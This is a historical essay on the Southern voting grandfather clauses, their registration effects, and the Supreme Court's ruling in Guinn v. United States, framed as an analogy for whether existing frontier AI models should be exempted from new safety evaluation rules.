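# Grandfather clauses and the exemption of existing AI models from new safety evaluations

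## Whom did the Southern grandfather clauses exempt, and from what?

The original grandfather clauses were parts of Southern states' voting laws that excused men from a new test because they, or usually their forefathers, could have voted before a set date. Louisiana adopted the first one in 1898. North Carolina, Alabama, Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma had their own versions by 1910, and three of those five states used military service in place of a date. The tests applied to everybody on paper, but the exemption went almost entirely to white men, as its drafters intended. Lawyers now use the phrase for any exemption that leaves existing things under an old rule. Lawmakers face a similar choice about whether a law that makes developers test powerful AI models should apply to models people are already using.

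Only men could vote in the Southern states at the time, and they had to register first. A local official, the registrar, checked a man's age, residence and any other legal requirements before adding his name to the voter roll. Where a literacy test applied, the applicant also had to read, write or explain a text, usually a passage from a constitution, and the registrar judged whether he passed. According to ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina, white registrars there often gave Black applicants passages that legal scholars found hard to interpret, and gave white applicants far easier ones.

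A poll tax was a flat yearly charge on each man, who could not vote unless he had paid it. Louisiana's was a dollar a year, and a voter needed receipts for the two previous years, according to *Louisiana Constitution of 1898* in 64 Parishes.

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny or curtail a citizen's vote because of "race, color, or previous condition of servitude". It left them free to set other qualifications, so a Southern legislature that could not bar Black men by name could still bar men who were unable to read. That would exclude many Black men, because slavery had ended only a generation earlier.

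### The Louisiana clause, part by part

In 1896 Louisiana's Democratic governor, Murphy J. Foster, won re-election against a coalition of Republicans, sugar growers and the farmer-based Populist Party. In *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), which struck down a later voting test, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana called that election the turning point. Black votes had decided the result in many parishes (counties), and white voters had shown that they could split. Foster asked the legislature for a constitutional convention, which met in February 1898 and adopted a new constitution on 12 May.

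Article 197 of that constitution, which the documents site History Matters reprints, gave a man two ways to qualify. He could show that he could read and write by writing out his own application to register, in English or his mother tongue, under oath and in front of the registrar, with no help except the printed form. If he could not read and write, he could qualify instead by owning property in the state assessed at 300 dollars or more. If that property consisted only of movable goods, he also had to have paid the taxes on it.

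Section 5 then lifted both requirements for several groups of men:

- any man who had been entitled to vote, in whatever state he then lived, on or before 1 January 1867;
- the sons and grandsons of such men, if they were at least twenty-one when the constitution was adopted;
- immigrants who had become citizens before 1 January 1898, and who mostly had no American grandfather to point to.

Each man needed five years' residence in Louisiana and had to claim the exemption in person before 1 September 1898, which gave him about three and a half months. Registrars kept a separate list of these men, recording whether each claimed as an old voter, a son or a grandson, and sent sworn copies to the Secretary of State and the parish court. Men on the list could register for every later election without meeting either test. Anyone who missed the deadline was, in the drafters' words, "forever denied"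 the exemption.

The exemption depended on whether a man or his ancestor had been entitled to vote, although summaries of the clause, including the one in 64 Parishes, often refer to ancestors who were registered voters. A man who had never registered or voted qualified if the law of his state would have let him vote in 1867. A white twenty-year-old in May 1898 was too young to be exempted through his grandfather, and when he came of age he faced the same tests as anyone else. The convention had exempted a fixed group of adults that no one could join later. Section 5 excused men only from the "educational or property qualifications", so the exemption did not cover the poll tax.

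The clause's effect depended on its date. On 1 January 1867 Louisiana still had its constitution of 1864, which kept the vote for white men. Within the year the state's registration report listed nearly twice as many Black men as white, and the constitution of 1868 wrote Black men's right to vote into state law. If the delegates had written 1869 instead of 1867 and changed nothing else, the clause would have exempted most of Louisiana's Black men and their grown sons. A few Northern states had let Black men vote before the Civil War, so the wording excluded nearly every Black family in the country rather than all of them.

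### Six states, two kinds of exemption

The other five states did not copy Louisiana word for word. The table gives the terms of each clause.

| State and year | Cut-off date, or service in its place | Who inherited the exemption | Enrolment closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, 1898 | Entitled to vote on or before 1 January 1867 | Sons and grandsons aged 21 or over in May 1898 | 1 September 1898 |
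| North Carolina, 1900 | Entitled to vote on or before 1 January 1867 | All lineal descendants | 1 December 1908 |
| Alabama, 1901 | Service in a listed war | All lawful descendants | 20 December 1902 |
| Virginia, 1902 | Wartime service before the constitution's adoption | Sons only | End of 1903 |
| Georgia, 1908 | Service in a listed war | All lawful descendants | 1 January 1915 |
| Oklahoma, 1910 | Entitled to vote, or living abroad, on 1 January 1866 | All lineal descendants | Never |

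North Carolina adopted Louisiana's cutoff date but made its exemption more generous. The legislature first proposed its amendment in 1899, and the version it enacted in 1900, which 50 Constitutions (1900) reproduces, kept the exemption and moved the poll-tax deadline from March to May. Applicants had to be able to read and write any section of the state constitution in English, unless they or a direct ancestor could have voted by the start of 1867. Enrolment under the exemption stayed open until December 1908, so a white boy who was thirteen in 1900 would come of age in time to use it. The state kept a permanent record of the men who enrolled this way and never required them to take the reading test, an arrangement election law calls permanent registration.

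Alabama, Virginia and Georgia based their exemptions on military service instead of a date. Under Section 180 of the Alabama Constitution, a man could register until 20 December 1902 if he had served honourably in any listed war from the War of 1812 to the war with Spain, including on either side of the Civil War, or was the lawful descendant of a man who had. For descendants, the list went back to the American Revolution. According to the University of Alabama School of Law, the provision was nicknamed the "fighting grandfather" clause.

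As worded, the soldiers' exemption was less lopsided than Louisiana's, because it covered Black veterans of the Union army and their sons. But Confederate service was common in white families, and the word "lawful" excluded men born outside marriage, so a Black man born that way could not qualify through a white father's service. Louisiana's clause had no such word, and a few Black men registered there by naming white fathers.

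Alabama also had a third way to register, open to men "of good character" who understood the duties of citizenship, so the registrar decided who qualified. From January 1903 the permanent rules applied, in a section of the constitution that Justia reprints. A new applicant could qualify by reading and writing any article of the US Constitution and, unless he was physically unable to work, showing that he had been regularly employed. Otherwise he needed forty acres on which he lived or property assessed at 300 dollars.

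Virginia's exemption covered the fewest generations. The law, reprinted in the Virginia Center for Digital History's *Transcriptions of Suffrage Legislation*, admitted former soldiers and sailors and their sons, but not their grandsons, during general registrations in 1902 and 1903. It also admitted men who had paid at least a dollar in state property tax, and men who could give a "reasonable explanation" of a section of the constitution, even if the officers had to read it aloud to them. A man on this roll did not have to register again as long as he lived in the state and was not later disqualified.

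From 1904 a man registering for the first time had to apply in his own handwriting, without help, and answer under oath any questions the officers asked about his qualifications. He also had to have paid three years of poll tax. At the polling place, a man who had registered before 1904 could have help preparing his ballot, but a man who registered later could have help only if he was physically unable to prepare it himself.

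Georgia acted last of the three. The constitution published by the State of Georgia (1917) lists five ways to qualify, and a man needed only one of them:

1. service in a listed war;
2. lawful descent from someone who had served;
3. good character and an understanding of citizenship;
4. the ability to read and write a paragraph of the state or federal constitution;
5. ownership of forty acres on which he lived, or of property assessed at 500 dollars.

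Soldiers and their descendants had until 1 January 1915 to use the first two. Registrars entered their names on a permanent roster, and men on it could keep voting without meeting any of the other qualifications, as long as they met the ordinary residence and tax rules.

Oklahoma went furthest in the other direction. It had entered the Union with no reading test, and in 1910 it amended its constitution to require every voter to read and write any section of it. The amendment exempted men who had been entitled to vote "under any form of government" on or before 1 January 1866, men who had then been living in a foreign nation, and the descendants of both. *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court case that struck down the clause, quotes the text. Because the exemption had no closing date, a white Oklahoman born in 1950 could in principle have claimed it. A Black Oklahoman whose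 ancestors had been slaves in 1866 would have had to pass the test, and so would his grandchildren.

### Existing voters had no protection

The grandfather clauses let men register without passing the tests, but men who passed could also register. The common claim that a man could register only if he or his ancestor could have voted in 1867, which appears in the introduction on History Matters, is therefore wrong. By law, a Black man in Louisiana who could write out his application, or who owned 300 dollars' worth of property, had the same right to register as a white man who did so. In practice, whether he could register depended on the registrar.

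The other mistake is to read the modern meaning of "grandfather clause" into the Southern ones. A modern clause protects what exists when the rule changes, as when a city bans new billboards but leaves the old ones standing. A Southern clause built that way would have exempted the men on the rolls in 1898, many of them Black. Louisiana had 130,344 Black men on its rolls in January 1897, but it removed most of them under new registration laws before the convention met. The legislature ordered a fresh registration of every voter in the state after the convention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, so even the Black voters who had survived the earlier purge had to qualify again.

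In the summer of 1898, an illiterate white man of fifty with no property was exempt from Louisiana's literacy or property requirement for voting if his father could have voted in 1860, in Georgia or Ohio for example. If he enrolled by August, he kept his vote for life, even if he had never voted before. A Black man of the same age, also illiterate and without property, did not qualify for the exemption by having voted in every election since 1868.

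To get this result, the drafters set the cut-off date 31 years in the past in Louisiana, 33 in North Carolina and 44 in Oklahoma. According to NCpedia, the North Carolina date mattered because it came before any federal ban on racial discrimination in voting, when very few Black men anywhere could vote.

### The bargain behind the exemption

A grandfather clause alone removed nobody from the rolls, as people on both sides of the argument noticed at the time. In January 1900 The Caucasian (1900), a North Carolina newspaper, carried the objection that Louisiana's clause "does not get rid of a single negro vote" and served only to make voters of white men who could not read, owned nothing and paid no taxes. That summer *A Hand Book of Republican Misrule and Negro Domination* (1900), the North Carolina Democratic Executive Committee's campaign manual for the vote on the suffrage amendment, made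 much the same point in the clause's defence, arguing that the exemption disfranchised no one and made a difference only in combination with the reading test. The test kept people from voting, and the exemption protected white voters from it.

About 40 per cent of Louisiana's registered voters could not read in 1898. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Louisiana Officially Disenfranchises Black Voters and Jurors*, some officials estimated that the property and literacy requirements would shut out a quarter of the white men of voting age. The delegates adopted the clause in response. NCpedia calls the exclusion of illiterate whites in North Carolina "politically unacceptable". The same worry shaped Alabama's temporary rules, which the University of Alabama School of Law describes as a way to placate white voters in the north of the state. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Alabama Constitution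 of 1901* likewise describes the soldiers' exemption and the good-character route as concessions to poor white men, most of whom would have struggled to meet the permanent requirements.

The Louisiana delegates could have copied Mississippi, which had recently given illiterate men an alternative to its reading test. A man could qualify there by explaining a section of the constitution that the registrar read to him, and the registrar decided whether the explanation was good enough. Many delegates wanted this "understanding clause", but the convention rejected it as "based on fraud", since it could spare white men only if registrars judged their answers dishonestly. An exemption based on a past date did not depend on dishonest registrars. Governor Foster later praised the new constitution to the legislature for securing white supremacy without subterfuge.

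On 19 February 1898 Booker T. Washington, head of the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, sent the convention an open letter, which Alabama Mosaic preserves. He wrote that Black citizens did not object to an educational or property test, but wanted the law so clear that no official would feel tempted to read it one way for a white man and another way for a Black man. The convention did write a clear rule, but it put the inequality in the text.

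The convention's leaders were open about their purpose. Thomas Semmes, who chaired the judiciary committee and had once been president of the American Bar Association, said the delegates had met "to establish the supremacy of the white race". The convention's president, Ernest Kruttschnitt, regretted near the end that the delegates could not simply write universal white manhood suffrage into the constitution. He did not care whether the clause looked ridiculous. "Doesn't it let the white man vote," he asked, and "doesn't it stop the negro from voting"? He said that was what they had come for. The delegates then put the constitution into force without a popular vote.

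North Carolina's legislature needed voters to approve its amendment, and the state's Democrats campaigned hard on the exemption. The Democratic Executive Committee of North Carolina told readers that the amendment would never have gone to the people if the drafters had not found a way to "let every native white man vote". The committee said an illiterate man would not have to prove that his great-grandfather could vote in 1867, only "that he is a native white man". He would register once, before December 1908. The committee presented this as an improvement on the existing system, under which he had to check that his name was on the books at every new registration.

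The same manual also gave a respectable reason for the exemption, and people defending quite different exemptions reason in a similar way. It argued that a voter needs to know something of public affairs, and that the reading test checks for knowledge gained from books. But a voter can also learn by taking part in government, or from parents who did, and the exemption accepted this long experience in place of the test.

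The argument from experience fails because the clause did not measure experience. A white man of twenty-one who had never voted qualified by descent, while a Black man who had voted for thirty years did not. The committee replied that Black men had voted "as a race" and not on their own judgement, which conceded that the test was race and not experience. Its talk of experience was a pretext, and it made little effort to hide its real purpose. Elsewhere in the same manual it boasted that voters had elected the legislature to make white supremacy "enduring and perpetual". The pretext was meant for the courts, which would have to reconcile the amendment with the Fifteenth.

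The committee was asking illiterate white men to vote for a reading test they could not pass, on the promise that they would be exempt. Republicans and Populists warned poor white men that judges might strike out the exemption as racial discrimination and leave the test standing. These men would then lose their votes along with their Black neighbours. The committee answered that the sections containing the test and the exemption must stand or fall together. Even if the exemption held, it protected only these men and any sons who came of age before the deadline, and later sons would have to learn to read to vote.

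### From voters to AI models

The Supreme Court put an end to the voting clauses in 1915, but regulators and lawyers kept the phrase. Grandfathering now means leaving existing products or activities under the old rule while new ones must meet the new rule. A power station built before a clean-air law may keep running under the older, looser limits, sometimes until its owner expands it. Like Louisiana's clause, these exemptions pair a new requirement with a date that determines who or what is exempt, but the motives are usually different. Lawmakers want to pass a rule without shutting down what people already depend on, or they think it unfair to change the terms after someone has built the plant. The date is normally the day the rule takes effect, or close to it.

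The same choice now arises for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, which laws often define by the amount of computation used to train them. A government might impose an evaluation rule, which requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and to report the results or act on them. It might go further and impose a licensing rule, which requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model. Under either rule, people will already be relying on some models when it takes effect. Lawmakers then have to decide whether developers must test those models too, at once or after some extra time, or whether the models can stay in use untested indefinitely. The question is whether the history of the Southern literacy tests and their exemptions should change how they decide.

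## How many people did the clauses let in, and how many did the tests shut out?

In Louisiana, the state with the best records, the grandfather clause let in 111 Black men and probably kept the vote for tens of thousands of white men. The tests shut out many more people than that, but fewer than most accounts suggest, because about nine-tenths of the fall in Black registration came before the convention wrote the tests or the exemption.

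### Louisiana's rolls, 1888 to 1910

Louisiana recorded the race of its registered voters. *The Louisiana Story* (US Commission on Civil Rights, 1961) gives the counts for 1888 and 1898, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana gives those for 1897 and 1900.

| Date | Black voters on the rolls | White voters on the rolls | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 | 50% |
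| 1 January 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 | 44% |
| 1 January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 | 15% |
| 17 March 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 | 4% |

The number of registered Black voters kept falling after 1900. *64 Parishes* puts it at 1,342 by 1904, and the district court found 730 in 1910, less than half a per cent of the state's adult Black men. By then 27 of the 60 parishes had no registered Black voters, and another nine had only one.

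Some histories, including Medina's *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2015), date the figure of 130,344 to 1896. Medina took it from the evidence in a lawsuit by David Ryanes, a former slave who had been on the voter rolls for thirty years and lost his place under the new rules. The district court dates it to January 1, 1897, so both dates presumably refer to the same count, taken at the turn of the year.

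### Most of the fall came in 1897

The Equal Justice Initiative reports 130,000 Black voters "before the new Constitution," 5,000 in 1900 and 1,000 in 1904, and attributes the whole drop to the constitution. But most of that drop came before the convention met in February 1898. Between January 1, 1897, and January 1, 1898, the rolls lost 117,442 Black voters and 89,955 white ones. By 1904 they had lost another 11,560 Black voters.

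64 Parishes attributes the 1897 collapse in registration to voting laws that the Democrats had passed in the previous two years, but does not name them. The most likely cause is an 1896 registration law. The pattern fits a rule that made everyone register again under harder conditions, because both races dropped off the rolls together, Black men much more heavily, and many of the white men later came back. A purge aimed only at Black voters would not have cut the white rolls by more than half.

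In 1965 the Supreme Court said that about 44 per cent of Louisiana's registered voters were Black when the state adopted its grandfather clause in 1898. That was the share in January 1897, when 130,344 of 294,432 registered voters were Black. By the time the delegates met to draft the clause, the share had fallen to about 15 per cent.

The smaller electorate also decided whether to hold a convention. According to 64 Parishes, the vote on calling one took place only after the rolls had shrunk, and the proposal passed by 36,178 to 7,578. Medina dates this vote to 1896, the year of the act that provided for it. About 44,000 men voted, compared with about 178,000 in the 1892 election for governor. A referendum normally draws fewer voters than a governor's race, but not three-quarters fewer.

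Some of the 130,344 may not have been real voters. The Equal Justice Initiative gives the state's Black population as 650,804, and roughly one American in five at the time was a man of voting age. That makes about 130,000 Black men old enough to vote, so the 1897 rolls would have had to include practically all of them. The rolls probably still listed men who had died or moved away, and perhaps invented names, which is plausible because ballot-box stuffing was common in Louisiana. If so, fewer than 117,442 living men lost the vote in 1897, though the number was still very large.

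### What the constitution added

Judging by the raw counts, the constitution appears to have had little effect on Black registration. Registration fell by 7,582 between January 1898 and March 1900, about 6 per cent of the total fall since 1897.

That understates the constitution's effect, because the number of white men on the rolls rose by 51,304 during the same two years, to about three-quarters of the 1897 level. If Black registration had recovered to the same degree, about 100,000 Black men would have been on the rolls in 1900 instead of 5,320. This is a crude calculation, since the exemption itself produced some of the white recovery, but it better shows how the constitution kept Black men from getting back onto rolls that the earlier laws had emptied.

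Thomas Kernan, a delegate, published the convention's forecasts, which *The Louisiana Story* quotes at length. He thought probably no more than 10 per cent of Black men of voting age could pass the literacy test, and certainly no more than 20,000. He considered it harder than any other state's, because a man had to know the facts that entitled him to vote and "reckon time and remember dates and places". He expected the property alternative to admit about 1,000 more Black men, along with 5,000 or 6,000 illiterate white men. He expected the tests to disfranchise more than 100,000 Black men in all.

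Kernan's upper limit of ten per cent would have been about 13,000 men, close to the number of Black voters still on the rolls when the convention met. Two years later fewer than half that many were registered, and by 1904 about a tenth as many. Kernan may have overestimated how many could pass, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the written test was not the only obstacle. Registrars could fail men who should have passed, and many men may not have thought it worth the trip to apply.

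Registration figures from New Orleans are some evidence that the tests themselves mattered. Black registration there fell from 14,177 to 1,493, according to the figures in the Ryanes case, which left about one voter in ten, compared with about one in thirty in the rest of the state. The city had a long-established class of educated and property-owning Black families, who were better placed to meet a reading or property requirement. However, harsher registrars in the countryside would produce the same difference, and we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

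### The men who used the exemption

*64 Parishes* reports that 111 Black men enrolled under Louisiana's clause. It gives no matching count of white men, although officials could have made one from the registrars' separate lists. Kernan's forecast is the best guide to the scale. He reported estimates that the tests alone would exclude between 20,000 and 40,000 white voters, and he settled on 30,000. The convention thought that "too dear a price to pay", even for excluding more than 100,000 Black men.

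If 30,000 white men needed the exemption, it can explain only part of the recovery of 51,304 in white registration. At least 21,000 of the men who returned to the rolls could presumably have qualified without it but had not re-registered by January 1898.

The exemption did not protect every white voter either. The white rolls were 38,651 names shorter in 1900 than in 1897, although Kernan wrote that the exemption kept the vote for practically every white man who had it in 1898. The district court estimated that the constitution disfranchised 20,000 to 30,000 white voters. Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*, an advocacy group's summary of research, reports that many poor white men never claimed the exemption. They had only three and a half months to do so.

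Democracy Docket also reports that white registration fell 40 per cent in the two years after the constitution. This does not match the state's counts, which show a fall of 24 per cent between 1897 and 1900 and a rise of 69 per cent between January 1898 and March 1900.

North Carolina's exemption covered all descendants and stayed open much longer, and its drafters had either overlooked or accepted that some Black families could use it. Free Black men could vote in the state until 1835, so a man whose grandfather had been free and of age before then could inherit the exemption. Fourth Generation Inclusive's *Voter Registration under the Grandfather Clause*, a genealogist's transcription of county election records, lists 33 men of colour who enrolled this way in Sampson County between 1902 and 1906 and 30 in Wayne County in 1902. Five of the Wayne County men named the same ancestor, Absalom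 Artis, who was 70 in the 1860 census.

The registrars do not seem to have checked these claims closely. Hardy Brewington of Sampson County, aged 56, qualified by naming himself, although he was born after the state had taken the vote from free Black men. The two lists cover only two counties, so they cannot give a state total, but they do show that the clause screened applicants imperfectly even where officials applied it.

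Gillman, Graber and Whittington report in *Guinn and Beal v. United States*, an extract for their constitutional law textbook, that 57 of the 55,684 African Americans in Oklahoma as of 1900, or about one in a thousand, met the standard for Oklahoma's exemption. The 55,684 includes women and children, who could not have voted anyway. If one in five were men of voting age, only about 11,000 would have been. The figures also date from seven years before Oklahoma became a state and ten years before it adopted the clause.

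The figure of 57 counts the people the exemption would have covered, not those who enrolled under it or those who could vote. It does show how completely the 1866 date separated the two races.

### Violence and the poll tax

Violence was part of Louisiana politics throughout this period, but it does not explain when Black voters disappeared from the rolls. *The Louisiana Story* describes rioting around the elections of 1878 and 1884, and armed men forcing Black members of a parish governing body to resign in 1879. In 1887 planters and other white men massacred striking Black sugar workers at Thibodaux. Yet in 1888 the rolls had slightly more Black voters than white. Two decades of terror had affected how Black men voted and whether officials counted their votes honestly, but had not taken their names off the rolls. Then, starting in 1897, nine in ten were gone within a year. Violence may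 well have mattered more after that, when a man who wanted to vote had to ask a white official in person.

The effect of the poll tax is hard to see in these figures because a man without his receipts could be registered and still be unable to vote. 64 Parishes notes that he also had to get to the courthouse to pay, which could mean losing a day's work if he was poor. Exempted white men had to pay the tax too, so registration overstates how many men of either race could vote after 1898.

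History Matters estimates that the era's restrictions together cut overall turnout by more than a third and Black turnout by almost two-thirds. Black registration in Louisiana fell much further, by 96 per cent in three years, but the two measures are not directly comparable because many registered Black men had not been able to vote freely even before the new laws.

### A test without an exemption

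The totals for 1897 to 1904 cannot isolate the effect of a voting test, because the whole state changed its rules at once. A later Louisiana test allows a cleaner comparison, because only some parishes enforced it. In 1921 the state adopted the "understanding clause" that the convention of 1898 had rejected. The clause applied statewide and let the registrar judge each applicant's explanation. According to Democracy Docket, the parishes that enforced it did so mostly between 1955 and 1965.

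Only some parishes used the test, so *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) estimates its effect by taking the change in registration in those parishes and subtracting the change in the others. This method assumes that registration in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points where registrars used the test, and white registration hardly changed.

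The parishes that enforced the test had larger Black populations, so registration there may already have been changing differently. Keele, Cubbison and White's *Appendix* (2021) therefore re-estimates the effect by comparing parishes with similar registration rates in 1950, before most of the enforcement. Across 63 parishes, the estimated effect was a fall of 29.8 points in Black registration (95 per cent confidence interval 19.0 to 40.7) and a fall of 2.2 points in white registration, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This method and the original one rest on different assumptions. If either set holds, the true effect should lie between the two estimates, which are almost the same.

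They also checked whether the two groups of parishes had been moving apart between 1940 and 1950. They found a gap of about five points in Black registration, which could be chance (p = 0.13) but is not trivial. If the whole gap were real and had continued at the same pace, it would account for about a sixth of the effect, still leaving a fall of about 25 points.

The study does not measure the effect of the grandfather clause or the tests of 1898. By the 1950s Black registration had been recovering for some years, and the politics were different. But it shows that a test could exclude Black voters on a large scale and spare white ones with no exemption in the law, as long as registrars had enough discretion. Registrars in the 1950s could favour white applicants one at a time, and this seems to have separated voters by race more precisely than the exemption that the convention of 1898 wrote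 to favour white men. White registration in 1900 was still 24 per cent below its 1897 level despite that exemption, though the comparison is not a fair one because the 1898 rules also included a poll tax and a fresh registration.

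## How did the Supreme Court see through the exemption?

The Supreme Court could find no reason for Oklahoma's 1866 cut-off date except that it fell four years before the Fifteenth Amendment. On 21 June 1915, in *Guinn v. United States*, it held the clause void, with no dissent. The justices relied on the clause's wording and date, and their opinion does not cite the speeches about white supremacy or any count of who had used the exemption.

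### The prosecution

Oklahoma joined the Union in 1907 with a constitution that gave the vote to male citizens over 21 who met short residence requirements. The legislature proposed the reading test and its exemption in March 1910, and voters adopted them together at the party primaries on 2 August. The ballot favoured the amendment. Each paper carried the words "For the Amendment", which opponents had to strike out in pencil. Officials counted unmarked papers as votes in favour, even if the voter had missed the question.

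The Supreme Court of Oklahoma upheld both the ballot and the clause in *Atwater v. Hassett* (1910) on 26 October, thirteen days before a congressional election. Two days before the election, The Shawnee Daily Herald (1910) printed a circulating notice headed "DANGER!". It advised people to read the grandfather clause before they tried to vote, and noted that the state's highest court had upheld it. The paper added that officers would be at the polls to arrest anyone who interfered with enforcement.

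On 8 November two election officers, Frank Guinn and J. J. Beal, enforced the amendment by turning away Black men who had been entitled to vote under the original constitution. Oklahoma Republicans thought Black voters held the balance of power in the state and asked President Taft's administration to act. The administration declined, according to Gillman and colleagues, but in June 1911 local federal attorneys indicted the two men for conspiring to deprive citizens of their rights, a crime that carried up to ten years in prison.

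A criminal charge avoided an obstacle that had stopped earlier challenges. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), a Black citizen of Alabama asked the Supreme Court to make a registrar enrol him as a voter. The Court refused, and told him that relief from a political wrong by a state had to come from its people or from the political branches of government. The Oklahoma prosecutors needed a court only to decide whether the men at the polling place had had a right to vote, not to run a registration office.

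The trial judge told the jury that the amendment was invalid, but that officers who had honestly believed it was valid were not guilty. To convict, the jurors had to find that Guinn and Beal knew or believed the Black voters were entitled to vote and had turned them away because of their race. They convicted both men, even though Oklahoma's highest court had upheld the clause less than two weeks before the election. The federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, then asked the Supreme Court whether the amendment was valid, and whether it was void as applied to men whose ancestors could not vote in 1866 because they were slaves.

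### The defence

The officers' lawyers argued that the clause did not mention race and exempted anyone, Black or white, whose ancestor could have voted by 1866. If more white men than Black men qualified, they said, the difference came from people's histories and not from the law. They also argued that judges had no power to examine why a legislature had proposed an amendment or why the people had adopted it.

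Recent decisions gave this argument some support. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), the Court had accepted Mississippi's reading-and-understanding test, although the state's own supreme court had written that the state's constitutional convention "swept the circle of expedients" to obstruct Black voting. The justices reasoned that the test did not discriminate on its face and that nobody had shown that officials applied it unfairly. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma relied heavily on that ruling.

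Oklahoma's judges also gave a reason for the exemption. They presumed that a man entitled to vote by 1866 was fit to vote, and they presumed the same of his descendants, crediting them with his "virtue and intelligence". Everyone else had to show that he could read and write. The judges noted that Black men from Massachusetts or Vermont, where they could vote before the Civil War, were also exempt.

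Before the Supreme Court ruled, Julien Monnet, dean of the University of Oklahoma's law school, rebutted this reasoning in *The Latest Phase of Negro Disfranchisement* (Monnet, 1912). He pointed out that the clause also exempted anyone who had lived in a foreign country in 1866, and his descendants, even if that country held no elections. Nobody could seriously argue that living abroad prepared a man to vote in Oklahoma better than living in Alabama did. Monnet did not campaign for Black suffrage, and he thought full enforcement of the Fifteenth Amendment would be "little less than a national calamity". He still predicted that the Court would strike the clause down if it had to decide the point.

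### Moving the date

The federal government's lawyer, Solicitor General John W. Davis, began by noting that to apply the clause, an Oklahoma official had to find out whether a man or his ancestor had been entitled to vote in 1866 or earlier. That meant looking up the law of the place where the ancestor had lived, and in the former slave states those laws limited the vote to white men. Davis argued that by referring to them, the clause brought the word "white" into Oklahoma's constitution without printing it.

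He then asked the justices to replace 1866 with 1871. The Fifteenth Amendment had cancelled the word "white" in every state's voting law in 1870, so an official looking up the laws of 1871 would have found them "already purged of the vice of racial discrimination", and the clause would not have discriminated either.

Two illiterate men born in Georgia in 1840, one white and one a slave, might both have moved to Oklahoma by 1910. The 1866 date would have exempted the white man but not the Black man. An 1871 date would have exempted both men, along with their sons and grandsons, so the later date would have changed nothing for the white man.

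A date of 1871 would also have exempted almost everyone from the reading test. Most men born in the United States could have qualified through their own or an ancestor's right to vote by then, and immigrants had their own exemption. The test would have applied to a few other groups, such as members of Native American tribes that had no elected government. With the date at 1866, the test mainly affected the descendants of slaves.

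Chief Justice Edward White, who wrote the Court's opinion, reached the same result by looking for a reason behind the date. He accepted that states could set their own voting qualifications. But the Fifteenth Amendment had cancelled racial limits without any legislature having to act, and the Oklahoma clause rested entirely on a period before the Amendment. White could see no "peculiar necromancy in the time named" that would have made men fit to vote in 1866 and not at some other time. In his view, the drafters had no reason to pick a date before the Amendment unless they had it in mind. He concluded that the clause brought back the conditions that the Amendment had abolished.

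This answered the argument about motive without contesting it. White claimed no power to inspect what legislators had been thinking, and inferred the purpose from the text by eliminating every other explanation for it. His opinion does not depend on Davis's census figures, which showed that the clause excluded nearly all illiterate Black men and hardly any illiterate white men. Nor does it depend on Moorfield Storey's brief for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which urged the justices to judge the law by its purpose and effect.

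Davis's substitution and White's search for a reason combine into a test that works for any exemption with a cut-off date. The first step is to replace the date with another that would serve the stated purpose equally well and see whose treatment changes. If the change falls almost entirely on one group, and no reason unrelated to that group favors the original date, the stated purpose is a pretext.

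The search for a reason is necessary because moving any date affects somebody. In 1892 Maine adopted a reading test that exempted anyone who "now has the right to vote" and anyone aged sixty or over. If Maine had set its date five years earlier, some young men and recent arrivals would have lost the exemption, but they would have had little else in common. Maine also had an obvious reason for the date it chose, which was to avoid taking the vote from people who already had it.

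Maine exempted everyone who already had the right to vote when it adopted its amendment. Oklahoma's judges cited this as the same principle as their own state's exemption, which they said only extended it to descendants, but Oklahoma's rule was nearly the opposite. Maine's rule, applied in Oklahoma, would have exempted the Black men whom Guinn and Beal turned away.

Lawyers can ask the same question about any cut-off date, including one in a law on AI models, but the answer will seldom be as clear. In *Guinn*, the single event separating 1866 from 1871 was the prohibition that the government accused Oklahoma of evading.

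### Why the literacy test fell too

Both sides agreed that a state could lawfully require voters to be able to read and write. The defence could therefore argue that even if the exemption was void, the Court could strike it out and leave the test in force.

That would have cleared Guinn and Beal. If the test had stood alone, a Black man who could not read would have had no right to vote in November 1910, and officers who refused him would not have deprived him of one. Monnet had seen this problem in 1912. He had also seen that treating the whole law as void raised a difficulty, because a void law gives nobody a right to vote either.

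The Court's general rule favoured the defence. When judges remove an unlawful provision, a lawful one beside it normally survives, and White thought judges should be especially slow to abandon that rule in voting cases. He allowed two exceptions, one where the text plainly required both parts to fall and one where keeping the lawful part would produce a result so strange that the lawmakers could not have intended it.

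Oklahoma's amendment came under the first exception. It said that "no person" in the exempt group should lose his vote because he could not read and write. If the Court had removed only the exemption, the test would have applied to the very people the amendment protected from it. The Court therefore struck down the whole amendment, and the original constitution, which had no reading test, still decided who could vote. That also dealt with Monnet's second difficulty, since the Black voters' rights came from the original constitution and not from the void amendment.

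The Court did not rule on the convictions, which stood in the end. Ballotpedia's *Guinn & Beal v. United States* gives the outcome as an affirmance, but the Court only answered the two questions and left the appeal to the Eighth Circuit. That court still had many other points to settle, beginning with whether the record showed that the grand jury had returned the indictment in open court.

In 1900, North Carolina's Democrats had promised illiterate white voters that the literacy test and the exemption from it would stand or fall together. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the Association's magazine, *The Crisis*, suspected that Southern leaders had never meant such promises seriously and did not expect the exemption to survive. *The Grandfather Clause* (Du Bois, 1915) called the exemption a "gold brick", meaning a swindle, which persuaded poor white men to help destroy the Black vote and left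 them weaker against their employers. If he was right, the best outcome for the leaders was for a court to strike out the exemption and keep the test, which the Court refused to do in Oklahoma.

The refusal made sense because Oklahoma's legislature and voters had approved a reading test only with an exemption for nearly all white men. A court that removed the exemption would have imposed a different law, one that took the vote from many people who had been promised they would keep it. When a rule passes only because some people are exempt, a judge who strikes out the exemption has to either impose the rule on people it was meant to spare or drop it.

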